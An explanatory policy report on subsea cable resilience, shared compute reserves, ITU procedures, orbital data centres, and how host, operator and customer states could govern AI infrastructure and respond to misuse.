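Slow repairs increase total outages more than they increase outages on any single path. If delays with permits and ships stretched the repair to 55 days, each path would be down 5% of the time. A single path would be down two and a half times as long, but all three would be down at once more than fifteen times as long, or about 66 minutes a year. A government that speeds up its permits therefore makes its existing spare cables more useful.

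Backup links protect service only if they fail independently. On 6 September 2025 several cables failed near Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, including SEA-ME-WE 4 and IMEWE, two of the links between Europe and South Asia. Connections slowed in the Gulf, Pakistan and India, and Microsoft rerouted traffic for its Azure cloud and warned customers to expect delays. Jeddah has seven landing stations, run by four companies, with 14 cable landings between them, according to slides from Menas Associates (2025). A bank that bought capacity from all four companies could still have had all its links under the same stretch of sea.

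Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, call this gap between apparent and physical independence "illusory resilience". They studied 68 cable systems on 12 intercontinental routes and checked whether the two cables in each same-route pair landed within 25 kilometres of each other. This was true of 31% of pairs on the transatlantic route, 81% in the Red Sea, and all pairs on the East Asian and India–Gulf routes. Changing the distance to 50 or 10 kilometres shifted no route's figure by more than 20 percentage points.

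They then tested the rule against 11 pairs of cables that were damaged together in 2024, and it identified ten. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the 11 pairs come from only four events, and six of them from a single rock slide off West Africa. Two of the Red Sea pairs also include SEA-ME-WE 5, which Sahoo and Acharya do not list among the damaged cables when they describe that event. The rule missed the Baltic pair, whose landing points are 357 kilometres apart but whose routes crossed the path of the same anchor. Landing points are therefore a useful warning sign, but a buyer still needs the owners' maps of the whole route.

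Multiplying the cables' separate risks greatly understates the expected outage if one event can cut them all. If such an event cut all three of the hospitals' cables for 30 days once every ten years, the hospitals would lose service for an average of 72 hours a year, about a thousand times the four minutes above. The customer state should pay for a third cable only if it lands somewhere else and follows a route well away from the first two.

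### Losing a cable and losing the data centre

Text from an AI model takes up very little of a cable. Language models produce text in words or pieces of words. Suppose a million people in the customer state each receive 50 of these a second, at a generous 100 bytes each:

1,000,000 × 50 × 100 bytes × 8 bits = 40 gigabits a second

A modern cable might carry 400 terabits a second, so this load of 40 gigabits a second is one ten-thousandth of its capacity. If two of the three cables broke, the extra load would barely affect the third. If all three broke, satellite links could plausibly supply the 400 megabits a second that 10,000 hospital staff would need. Medical scans and video would need far more.

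The data centre has no such backup. If it fails, the service stops even if all three cables are intact. A data centre that ran 99.9% of the time would still leave the hospitals without AI for nearly nine hours a year, more than a hundred times as long as three independent cables would. The customer state should therefore spend first on a second place to run the model.

At the power figures given earlier, the state's 40 megawatts supply roughly 22,000 to 31,000 chips. An idle duplicate of that capacity would cost about $1.6 billion, at almost $40 billion a gigawatt. By comparison, Constable and colleagues estimate that a repair ship costs perhaps $150 million.

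### What could do the work of a repair ship

Customers could share a reserve as cable owners share a repair ship. Suppose ten customers in different countries each need 40 megawatts, and each one's usual data centre is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. Without a reserve, each customer loses about 88 hours of service a year. With one shared 40-megawatt reserve, a customer loses service only when its own data centre and another customer's are down at the same time, which is less than eight hours a year. Each customer's share of the building cost falls to $160 million. The reserve would need to be on a different power grid from the customers' usual data centres, and preferably use different software, or a single fault could leave all ten needing it at once.

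Outside work could reduce the cost further. Maintenance agreements let a ship take other jobs that it can drop when an owner calls. A reserve could likewise run work that can wait, such as reviewing documents overnight or training small models, and stop when a member needs the chips. Members could also use the ships' order of priority, so that a hospital with no alternative is served before a ministry that has one.

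Parts of this already exist inside single companies. The AWS options described earlier move requests between data centres to balance load, and Amazon helped customers move elsewhere after the drone strikes in the Gulf. These measures do not help if the whole company fails or its government orders it to stop. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function, but it cannot ensure that another supplier will have chips free when they need them. AI data-centre operators do not appear to have any mutual-aid agreement on the scale of ACMA.

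Scarce chips are one obstacle to a shared reserve of computing. Operators can sell nearly all the advanced computing they have, so every chip they hold in reserve loses them revenue, and export controls limit which countries can host a reserve. Operators also have less reason to cooperate than cable owners do, because a rival's outage may bring them business. Customers, insurers or governments would probably have to pay the standing charge for keeping the reserve available.

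Secret model weights are a harder obstacle. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a company that has them can run the model. Copying a trillion weights at one byte each over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take 80 seconds. But the developer may have spent heavily on training and will not want to leave a copy with a competitor. A repair ship can splice a rival's cable without learning anything valuable, while a company that hosts a rival's model would hold the rival's most important asset.

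Some developers, including Anthropic, already let several cloud companies offer the same model, so a customer can arrange a second supplier without anyone sharing weights in an emergency. Chips that keep a model encrypted while it runs could widen the choice of hosts, if developers trust the chips. A customer state can also keep a copy of an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and run it on a small number of its own chips.

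A backup model may give a doctor a different answer from the usual model, whereas a spare cable delivers exactly the same message. The hospitals would therefore have to test the backup on their own cases beforehand and repeat the tests whenever either model changed. They would also need to keep copies of their records where the backup could access them, since a model is of limited use without the patient's history.

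### When the operator goes bankrupt

Cables tend to stay in service when their owners fail. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in 2002, and its cables stayed in service while the company found a buyer. Running a cable costs little compared with laying it, so creditors usually gain by keeping it going.

Creditors of an AI operator may instead prefer to sell the chips while they are still worth something, because the building uses power every hour. Electricity for the hospitals' 40 megawatts would cost about $28 million a year at $80 a megawatt-hour, before staff and maintenance. The licence terms suggested earlier give customers 12 months to move if the host revokes the licence, and the same period would suit a bankruptcy. The host could require the operator to put a year's running costs for foreign customers into a separate account that the operator's creditors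 cannot touch. The contract could also give those customers first claim on the machines for that year, and lenders would have to accept this before taking the chips as security.

Even then, the operator may not own the model. Software buyers sometimes use escrow, in which a neutral agent holds a program's source code and releases it if the supplier fails. Such an agent could also hold encrypted model weights and the instructions for running them, and release both only to a named replacement operator for the hospitals' use. A developer would resist this less than giving a copy to a rival, but it would still worry about theft, and an agent holding several companies' weights would be a tempting target. A small customer state would probably find it easier to enforce a promise of an open-weight backup that its own staff have tested.

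## Coordinating through the International Telecommunication Union

A small customer state that wants a shared reserve of chips, or a common way to report AI outages, has to agree on it with other governments. The ITU is an obvious place to try, since nearly every country belongs to it and it has dealt with cross-border communications since 1865. But while it runs a binding procedure for radio frequencies and satellite orbits, it can only advise on cables.

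ITU rules secured Tonga some satellite positions but did not oblige anyone to send a ship to repair its subsea cable. In the late 1980s this Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people claimed 16 positions in geostationary orbit, the ring 35,786 kilometres above the equator where a satellite appears stationary from the ground. Tonga had no satellites and planned to rent the positions out. Intelsat, which then ran most international satellites, protested. Tonga gave up most of its claims but kept valuable rights to the rest under ITU rules. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption severed Tonga's only subsea cable. ITU's *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026) describes how distance, scarce ships and dangerous conditions delayed the repair and left the country almost entirely offline for weeks.

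### From a filing to the register

The procedure for satellites is in the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds the ITU's members. Only governments can use it, so a satellite company has to persuade its own or another country's regulator to file on its behalf. For a typical communications satellite the steps are:

1. The government sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau a request that gives the planned orbit, frequencies and signal strength. The date of receipt matters because later filers generally have to work around earlier ones.
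2. The Bureau publishes the request. Governments that expect interference with their own systems have four months to object.
3. The filing government negotiates with the objectors, which the regulations call coordination. They might agree to lower the power, point the antennas elsewhere or divide up the frequencies.
4. The government notifies the Bureau of the frequencies the satellite will use. The Bureau checks them against an international table of permitted uses and looks at how coordination went.
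5. The Bureau enters the frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register. An entry that fits the table has a right to international recognition, so other countries must avoid interfering with it.
6. The company brings the frequencies into use within seven years of the original filing, or the Bureau cancels the entry. A geostationary satellite has to stay in position, able to transmit, for 90 days in a row.

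The seven-year deadline is meant to stop governments from holding rights for satellites that nobody builds. It worked poorly for constellations of thousands of satellites, because a company could secure rights for all of them by launching one. In 2019 governments therefore added milestones for the main satellite broadband frequencies. A company must launch 10% of its constellation within two years of the end of the seven-year period, half within five years and all of it within seven. If it misses the 10% milestone, it keeps rights to only ten times the number of satellites it has launched. Speculative filings have continued. In 2021 Rwanda filed for a constellation of more than 300,000 satellites.

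The Bureau can cancel an entry, but it cannot fine a company or switch off a satellite. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) explains that disputes go to the Radio Regulations Board, whose 12 elected members interpret the treaty. Governments can appeal to a World Radiocommunication Conference, which can also rewrite the regulations. The next conference is due at the end of 2027 (ITU, 2026).

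Iran tested the Board's authority in 2023 when it complained that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was operating on its territory without permission. The Board agreed that this broke the rules and asked the United States and Norway, which had made the filings for Starlink, to have the terminals in Iran disabled. Iranians were still using Starlink when their government shut down the internet in June 2025. Most operators follow the procedure without being forced because interference usually spoils the signal for both sides. In the Starlink dispute, however, SpaceX and its users in Iran lost nothing by ignoring the Iranian government.

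### What a government may cut off

The ITU Constitution covers cables as well as radio. Four of its articles would matter to the hospitals in the running example.

| Article | What governments agreed | What it means for the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | A government may cut off private telecommunications that seem dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency | The host state could block their traffic on security grounds |
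| 35 | A government may suspend international service, wholly or for certain countries or kinds of traffic, if it immediately notifies the other members through the Secretary-General | The host state could suspend traffic to their country, but would have to announce it |
| 36 | Governments accept no responsibility to users for damages | They could not use the Constitution to claim compensation |
| 38 | Governments must safeguard the channels and installations in their jurisdiction that international telecommunications need | The host state would have to protect its landing stations and its end of the cables |

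Under Article 34, a government that stops a telegram must tell the office that sent it, unless doing so would endanger the state. The article has no such requirement for other traffic, so a government that uses it to block a foreign AI service need not tell anyone.

Whether these articles cover the data centre depends on how the Constitution defines telecommunication, which is the "transmission, emission or reception" of signs, signals, writing, images or sounds. The routers and fibre links inside a data centre transmit signals, so Article 38 plausibly covers them. The chips compute answers, and computing is not transmission. If the chips were covered because there would be no answer to send without them, as an operator could argue, then every bank computer that answers a foreign customer would also be a telecommunications installation, and few governments would accept that.

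This leaves a gap in Article 35. If the host state cuts a data center's power or orders the operator to stop serving foreigners, the cables and routers at the customer's end keep working. The host has not suspended any telecommunications service, so it owes no notice. Even when the article applies, the notice comes with the suspension, which is too late for a hospital that needs time to switch to a backup.

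A drafter could fill the gap by adapting the article to require a government that orders an AI service to stop serving foreign users to inform the affected governments immediately, and to give them 30 days' warning except in an emergency. A host government would give up less than under the licence terms suggested earlier, because it could still stop the service. Customers would notice a breach because the service would stop without warning. Because a host could call every order an emergency, the rule should also require it to give its reasons and say when it expects to lift the order.

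### The advisory body on cables

The ITU and the ICPC set up their advisory body on cable resilience in November 2024, with 42 members from governments, companies, international organisations and universities. Nigeria's communications minister and the head of Portugal's telecoms regulator chaired it. Five intergovernmental bodies took part as consultants, including the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, whose involvement made sense because fishing gear breaks many cables. About 175 experts did the detailed work in three groups, on repair, risk and route diversity. Officials from China's industry ministry and Britain's technology ministry led the repair group together, which shows that governments could discuss permits and ships even if they would not trust each other's companies to own their cables.

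The members endorsed the recommendations in February 2026 and approved the explanatory reports on 10 July. Besides the national contact points and the directory of them described earlier, the repair group recommended that governments:

- clear repair ships and crews through customs in advance and drop duties on their equipment;
- relax the rules that reserve work in national waters for local ships;
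- plan for small teams with light equipment and underwater robots to handle breaks near the shore;
- keep a tested list of emergency contacts at cable companies, hold joint exercises, and agree beforehand what evidence each side will supply after a break.

It also encouraged several customers to fund repair ships jointly and station them at important hubs, and asked industry associations to map the regions that lack repair coverage.

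The body recommends better monitoring, seabed mapping and incident reporting to manage risk. It found that cables are concentrated in a few sea passages, and that small islands and the poorest countries often depend on very few of them. It therefore recommends more varied routes and new ways of financing them.

All of this is advice. Nine of the 11 repair recommendations use the word "encourage", and some apply only where national law permits. Under the recommendations, governments would also have much more to do than cable owners. Governments would remove barriers and offer incentives, while owners would mostly share good practice and sign longer maintenance contracts. This is unsurprising because cable owners dominate the ICPC, which helped to run the body. None of the repair recommendations would give governments a say in which cable a ship repairs first.

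The soft wording also has advantages. A government can adopt most of the list alone, without a treaty or a vote, and the work took only 20 months. The UN General Assembly noted the body's work in a December 2025 resolution and invited states to contribute their views. But ITU announced in July that the report completed the body's two-year programme, so its members will not be there to check how governments use the report.

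A similar body could suit AI outages, which raise similar practical questions about notice, backups and shared capacity. Rival governments could probably discuss these without agreeing on what AI should be used for. The ICPC brought the cable body a global database of faults and repair times that cable owners had built up over years. AI operators do not appear to pool their outage records, so an AI body would have to start by collecting them.

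### The split of 2012

Besides its Constitution and the Radio Regulations, the ITU has a third treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, which set general principles for telecommunications between countries. They date from 1988, and in December 2012 governments met in Dubai to update them. Russia, China and many Arab and African states wanted governments to have a larger role in running the internet. The United States and most of Europe wanted to leave that to the companies, engineers and civil society groups that had built it, an arrangement usually called the multistakeholder model.

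The 2012 text added articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and was accompanied by a non-binding resolution on the internet. Opponents feared that governments would use the articles to justify controlling what people sent. Of the 144 eligible delegations, 89 signed and 55 refused, including the United States and Britain. Some countries now apply the 2012 version and others the 1988 one.

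An expert group open to all members spent from 2023 to 2026 on what to do next. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that it could not agree even on whether operators use the treaty. One group of members surveyed the operators in its region and found none that did. Members elsewhere found operators that cite it in their contracts. The report lists four ways forward:

- stop discussing the treaty;
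- stop until there is a consensus;
- convene another expert group;
- hold a new treaty conference.

The group endorsed none of them. A regional organisation of mostly former Soviet states called for the conference, arguing that countries with no interest in the treaty should not stop the others from improving it.

Some members wanted the treaty to cover AI, among other subjects. A participant named Hill proposed requiring governments to ensure that AI does not have full autonomous control of critical systems in the international network, and that developers of AI used there are responsible for its output. Even this proposal would cover only AI that runs telecommunications networks, not a model that answers a doctor's question. Other members objected that an inflexible treaty is unsuited to a fast-changing technology. The history of the 1988 treaty supports their objection, since changes in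 the industry had made it outdated by 2012 and the attempt to update it left two treaties in force.

### What Doha decided

Delegates raised the dispute again at the ITU's plenipotentiary conference in Doha, held from 9 to 27 November 2026. The conference meets every four years to set the ITU's budget and priorities and elect its leaders. Two days before it opened, a group of African countries proposed changing how the ITU reviews the regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Others wanted to reopen treaty negotiations or end the review. Further proposals covered internet addresses, the security of the domain name system and who pays when networks exchange traffic.

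The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposed a new treaty conference, warning that it could repeat the 2012 split. The Internet Society has a stake in the outcome, since it supports the engineers who write internet standards outside the ITU. According to the paper, only governments vote at a plenipotentiary, while companies and civil society groups attend as observers. AI companies would have no vote on AI rules, though they own most of the infrastructure those rules would affect.

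CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 members took part in the conference and 158 signed its formal record, the Final Acts. The other 21, or 12% of participants, did not sign, compared with 38% in 2012. Not signing is not necessarily a protest, because a delegation may lack the formal authority to sign.

On cables, members agreed to strengthen resilience through research, technical help and sharing good practice. On AI, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists promoting its secure and interoperable use, supporting international standards and helping developing countries build skills. These decisions direct the ITU's own work but do not oblige host states to keep data centres running or operators to report failures.

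The outcome of the internet dispute is not public. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what happened to the proposals, and only authorised users can open the provisional Final Acts. If members had agreed to a new treaty conference, the ITU would probably have mentioned it in the announcement. Alexander wrote on 20 November, a week before the close, that open battles over internet governance appeared to be fading. She managed the American government's withdrawal from overseeing the domain name system and regards it as a success, so she is not a neutral observer. A drafter should read the final resolution on the regulations before assuming that the dispute is over.

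### Spectrum, chips and the transfer test

The satellite procedure is the ITU's strongest power, but it would be of little use for data centres. Satellite operators need each other to hold back because two transmitters on the same frequency can ruin each other's signals, whereas a data centre in Malaysia does not stop one in Brazil from working. Data centres may compete for chips, but the chipmaker's prices and its government's export controls determine who gets them.

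Electricity is the closest equivalent to spectrum on land, although it is scarce within a national grid rather than worldwide. Developers can reserve grid capacity for data centres they may never build, much as Tonga reserved orbits, while others wait years for power. A host state could apply the 2019 milestones to these reservations. If an operator had reserved 500 megawatts but was using only 30 at the 10% milestone, it would keep ten times what it was using, or 300 megawatts, and the grid company could offer the other 200 to someone else.

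The test gives more encouraging answers for data centres in orbit, and mixed ones for technical standards on AI.

| Question | Satellite radio links | Data centre in orbit | AI technical standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule settle the use of a space no state owns? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do all parties lose when someone breaks it? | Usually | Yes for interference, no for what the chips compute | Yes for shared formats, often no for safety |
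| Is most of the harm accidental? | Yes, apart from jamming | Yes for interference and collisions, no for misuse | Yes for faults, no for misuse |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Yes, by measuring the signal | They can see the satellite and its signals but not the computing | Easily for formats, only by testing for safety |
| Can the rule ignore what the infrastructure carries? | Yes | Yes for orbits and frequencies | Yes for formats, no for safety |

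### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI chips on satellites. Some orbits get almost constant sunlight, and satellites don't need a grid connection or local support. In May 2025 the Chinese organisations ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 computing satellites. The American start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit that November. In the same month Google announced Project Suncatcher, with two test satellites planned for early 2027. SpaceX made by far the largest proposal in January 2026, when it asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. The ITU has advertised a webinar on moving large-scale computing and storage into space.

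Data centres in orbit are difficult to engineer. A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate its heat. An ideal panel at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a 500-megawatt data centre would need more than half a square kilometre of panel. Engineers also cannot easily replace a failed chip. Google estimated that the cost of launching and running such a system could roughly match what a data centre on land spends on energy only if launch prices fell to about $200 a kilogram, which it thought possible by the mid-2030s.

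Suppose the operator in the running example nevertheless moved its 500 megawatts into orbit, on 5,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. The operator's government would file with the ITU and coordinate the radio frequencies with other countries. If the satellites used the main broadband frequencies, the operator would need one of them in service within seven years of the filing, 500 within nine, 2,500 within 12 and all 5,000 within 14. By then, the chips on the early satellites would be long out of date. The deadlines suit AI hardware less well than communications satellites, which can do the same job for years.

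The filing would also cover less than it appears to. The Radio Regulations define radio waves as electromagnetic waves below 3,000 gigahertz, and satellites usually link to one another with infrared lasers at around 193,000 gigahertz. SpaceX's plan relies mainly on such links, so most traffic between its satellites would fall outside the procedure. The operator would still need radio to control the satellites, and probably to reach the ground in cloudy weather. Coordinating frequencies also does not prevent collisions, which would be a serious risk with a million satellites, dozens of times as many as are in orbit today.

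Moving the data centre into orbit would change which governments have power over it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state can own any part of space, and the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. No host state could cut the power or send firefighters. The registering state would have a role like that of a ship's flag state, and the hospitals would depend on its willingness to act.

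The customer state would gain some control, however, if the hospitals connected directly to the satellites with dishes on their roofs. The Radio Regulations forbid anyone to operate a transmitting station without a licence from the government of the territory where it stands, so the operator would need the customer state's permission, which could come with conditions like those of a landing licence. The state has no such power over a data centre on foreign soil. Iran's experience with Starlink shows that a government may struggle to enforce the rule when the operator's own government does not help. An operator could also avoid needing the licence by sending traffic down to a ground station in a third country and on to the hospitals by cable.

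### Technical standards for AI

The ITU's third kind of work is writing technical standards, called Recommendations. They become binding only when a government puts them into law or a company puts them into a contract. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure to use them, because members generally have to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards.

Standards have worked well for cables. Study Group 15, an ITU committee of engineers, wrote the standards on which subsea cables are built. ITU's report on cable resilience credits them with enabling the capacity of optical networks to grow by an average of 40% a year for 40 years, a roughly 700,000-fold increase. Better lasers and amplifiers produced much of that growth, but suppliers could also sell to many more customers once their equipment fitted together. Companies follow these standards without an inspector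 because a terminal is useless if it cannot read the signal from the other end of the cable.

Some AI standards have the same advantage. A common format for sending requests to models would let the hospitals switch to a backup supplier without rewriting their software. Companies have already begun to write AI standards outside the ITU. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside data and tools, and a year later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a software industry body. The Internet Society supports the ITU's work on AI as long as the ITU keeps to its technical remit and does not duplicate other standards bodies' work. An ITU format would be of little use if companies had already settled on another.

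A safety standard is harder to sustain, since a model that does not meet it still runs and may be cheaper. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from two other international standards bodies that sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Certification shows that the company has procedures for managing risk, but not that a particular model gives safe answers.

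The most useful standard for the hospitals would be a short label on each answer, in a common format, giving the model's name and version and the country where it ran. Hospital software could then warn a doctor as soon as an operator short of chips substituted a weaker model, without the operator having to reveal anything about other customers. An operator could still mislabel a model, so the hospitals would need to send it test questions from time to time and compare the answers with those they had already checked.

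## Controlling what the infrastructure is used for

A label on each answer would let a doctor see which model had produced it and where, but it would not stop somebody else from asking the same model for help attacking the doctor's hospital. Most cable rules protect a link regardless of what it carries, and similar rules could protect a data centre regardless of what its chips compute. Governments, however, worry mainly about what AI chips are used to compute. A developer might train a model that is too dangerous to release, customers might misuse a model already on sale, or thieves might copy a model's weights and run it without safeguards.

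Cable owners could do little to control how AI is developed or used. A copy of a model's weights could cross a modern cable in a fraction of a second, and a harmful question takes up only a few kilobytes. Encryption makes both look like other traffic, and a developer can train a dangerous model without sending anything abroad.

EU law separates carrying information from computing. Under Article 4 of the Digital Services Act, a company that transmits other people's information is not liable for it if the company does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its content. A cable owner meets these conditions, but an AI operator does not, because its chips generate the answer.

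The separation between cables and AI services is less clear when one company owns both. Staple asks whether the owner of a private cable should have to limit bandwidth for AI services that fail local safety standards, such as those without proven guardrails. An owner could easily do this to its own AI service. It could not read another company's traffic, and slowing everything from that company's addresses would also slow hospitals' traffic. Staple also pointed to an FCC proceeding on giving priority to cables that export preferred AI models, which would have tied a landing licence to what the cable carried. The FCC's June 2026 order postponed requirements aimed specifically at AI.

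### Tapping the cable

Governments have long taken an interest in what cables carry. In 2013 The Irish Times' *British spy agency claimed to tap cables and share electronic data* described Tempora, an operation in which the British intelligence agency GCHQ attached probes to transatlantic cables where they land in Britain. The companies involved had agreed to this under warrants they were not allowed to reveal. GCHQ replied that its work was authorised, necessary and proportionate.

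Drawing on leaked documents, *GCHQ and UK Mass Surveillance* (2020), by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, counts at least 114 access points to 63 undersea cables or landing stations. On a cable between Denmark and Poland, the access ran through BT, which had rights to some of the cable's capacity but did not own it. A government that screened only the cable's owners would have missed this access. According to *Enemies of the Internet 2014* (2014), seven cables land at Bude in Cornwall, where GCHQ has a satellite monitoring station, and the American National Security Agency contributed £15.5 million to redevelop the site.

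In *The Use of Submarine Cable Infrastructure for Intelligence Collection*, Davenport (2025) finds no explicit international rules on tapping cables for their data or using them for underwater surveillance, and considers whether the law of the sea, telecommunications law or human rights law might apply instead. Cable landing stations are on land, so in practice the law of the host state matters most. Networks also meet further inland in buildings called carrier hotels, which often connect directly to the undersea cables. *Submarine Cables, Cybersecurity and International Law* describes security there as often farcical.

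The shared rules on subsea cables don't address the content the cables carry, but national laws do. States agreed to protect each other's cables and then read the traffic under their own laws. Tapping also differs from prohibition because it copies a message without stopping it.

Because of encryption, someone tapping the hospitals' cable would now learn when requests travelled, how large they were and which addresses they connected, but not their contents. The operator normally has to decrypt a request before the model can process it, so anyone who wants the contents has a reason to go to the data centre. A host state that can compel the operator may learn more about the hospitals' patients than the state where their cable lands.

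### When a cable becomes a sensor

Owners can now use a cable to observe the sea around it. The International Cable Protection Committee's *As fibre-optic sensing in submarine cables develops rapidly, governments should exercise restraint* (2026) explains several methods, including distributed acoustic sensing, in which a machine in the landing station sends laser pulses down a fibre and measures the faint light that scatters back. Strain on the fibre changes this light, so the owner can detect an approaching ship, a storm or whale calls and locate them to within a few metres. Until recently this worked only within about 100 kilometres of shore.

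Another way to detect disturbances uses the cable's ordinary traffic. Pressure on a fibre changes the polarisation of the light, the direction in which its waves vibrate. Receivers have always corrected for this and discarded the measurement. An owner that keeps it can detect a disturbance without changing anything on the seabed, but can locate it only to within the 60 to 100 kilometres between amplifiers.

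Adding sensors to telecommunications cables has made their legal status less clear. UNCLOS lets every state lay cables in another state's exclusive economic zone, but marine scientific research there needs the coastal state's consent, which researchers must request at least six months ahead. ITU's *Using submarine cables for climate monitoring and disaster warning* concluded that the treaty does not settle whether a telecommunications cable with sensors counts as research, and that coastal states would probably reach different answers. *Sensor Monitoring and Reliable Telecommunications (SMART) Submarine Cables and Marine Scientific Research* (2026) argues that using a cable to collect ocean data is research and needs consent in the zone. Richards (2026), in *The Multifunctional Seabed*, is more confident that existing law can accommodate the new uses.

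The International Cable Protection Committee holds that the freedom to operate a cable includes sensing that protects it. It warns governments against "jurisdictional creep", and its members would face more permits if the opposite view prevailed. The International Law Association's *Submarine Cables and Pipelines under International Law* (2026) agrees about protective monitoring outside the territorial sea, but adds that those who monitor must share their findings with the coastal state. Inside the territorial sea, the coastal state must consent to built-in sensors, and it should know whether and how the owner will use them.

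Builders have so far avoided the dispute by choosing waters where governments cooperate. One project connects mainland Portugal with the Azores and Madeira, and another connects Vanuatu with New Caledonia.

Cable law could ignore what cables were used for as long as they only carried messages. Now the owner's purpose may decide whether the owner needs permission, but a coastal state can't tell from the cable whether the owner is watching for anchors, measuring water temperature or tracking submarines.

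A data centre can change function even more easily, because an operator can switch chips from inference to training overnight by changing the software. The International Law Association's approach to sensors would suit a hosting licence. The operator could state at the start what it intends to run, and notify the host and customer states before it uses more than, say, a tenth of the chips for training. Those governments would then need a way to check what the operator is running.

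### One harmful request and three governments

Suppose someone in the customer state steals a hospital employee's password and uses the account to ask the model for code that will disable a local bank's payment system. The operator's safeguards fail, the model writes the code on chips in the host state, and the bank's payments stop the next morning. The cable companies that carried the request have done nothing wrong. The three governments have different powers to respond.

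| | Demand the records | Forbid the use | Order a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Can order local staff to hand over what is on the machines | Can forbid anything the chips do, for users everywhere | Can cut the power or close the building |
| Operator state | Can order headquarters to produce records the company controls abroad | Can bind the company wherever it works | Can order the company to stop serving a customer or a country |
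| Customer state | Can get the login records from the hospital, but needs the operator or another government for the rest | Can punish the thief and set conditions for selling the service | Can have the hospital close the account, or block the operator's traffic |

The customer state's police need the request, the answer and the address the thief connected from. Traditionally, they would make a formal request to the host or operator state, which can take months. Opderbeck notes that cloud computing led to disputes over records on servers in other jurisdictions. The best-known dispute began in 2013, when American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Congress ended it in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which obliges American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. If the operator is American, prosecutors in Washington could therefore get the records sooner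 than the police investigating the crime.

Since August 2026, authorities in EU member states have been able to order companies that offer certain online services in the EU to produce evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever the data is. Each company must name an office or representative in the EU to receive the orders. This requirement is the closest thing AI governance has to a landing station, because it gives the customer state somebody on its own territory to deal with. It is unclear whether every chatbot is covered, because the rules reach general online services only if storing data is a defining part of what they do.

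Orders can also conflict with the host state's law. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval. If the host state had such a law, the operator might have to break either that law or its own government's. The police may also not know which host state to ask. Under a global option like the AWS one, an operator can process two requests from the same account in different countries, so investigators may need its logs to find out where the model ran.

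A host state's prohibitions affect everyone who uses the chips it hosts. If the host banned AI advice on abortion, doctors in the customer state would lose it too, even if abortion was legal there. The customer state can also forbid a use, but it may be unable to punish a company with no assets on its territory. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers when people in the EU use their systems' output, but a fine only matters to a company that wants to keep selling there.

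The hospital can reset the password in minutes, which is the quickest and narrowest shutdown and needs no government. States have much blunter measures. *UK to introduce new laws to protect subsea cable systems* (Pearce, 2026) reports that Britain announced plans in October 2026 for laws that would let ministers demand that telecoms companies shut off connectivity. A host state could similarly use its ITU right to stop dangerous traffic. Either measure could cut off the hospitals along with the thief.

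Sanctions imposed by a government other than the customer's or the operator's can also lead to a shutdown. In July 2025 Microsoft, a US company, suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

An agreement between the three states could settle most of this in advance. The state where the crime took place would get the records within a day, and another state could refuse only by giving written reasons. Any shutdown would start with the account, then extend to the customer, and reach the whole service only if the danger continued. Governments would still disagree about what counts as a crime, so the agreement should list the offences it covers. Governments could easily agree to include attacks on banks and hospitals, but would find it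 harder to agree on political speech.

### What governments can observe

Governments have proposed or adopted several tools for learning how companies use AI chips. Each gives them a partial view.

| Tool | What a government could observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Who is training a very large model, and roughly how large | Smaller models, what the model can do, and how people later use it |
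| Identity checks on cloud customers | The name and payment details behind an account | Anyone using a stolen account or buying through a reseller |
| Rules on remote access to chips | Which company rents how many chips, and for how long | What it runs, and who may be behind it |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it, and for what |
| Workload checks | Whether a chip is busy, and perhaps on what kind of job | What the model was asked and what it answered |

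Reporting rules for training runs count arithmetic operations because developers can estimate that number before they know what the model will be able to do. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested that such reports could grow into advance risk assessments and eventually into official approval for each run, like the approval regulators give for rocket launches.

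Belfield acknowledged that his case would weaken if better algorithms let developers do more with less computing. That has largely happened. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A government relying on the American threshold would have received no report on them. The EU's lower threshold might cover more of them, but it would also cover more models that pose little danger.

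No threshold of this kind would reveal the bank attack. Suppose that the model uses two trillion operations to produce each piece of a word, and that the malicious code runs to 5,000 pieces:

5,000 × 2,000,000,000,000 = 10¹⁶ operations

The American threshold is ten billion times higher.

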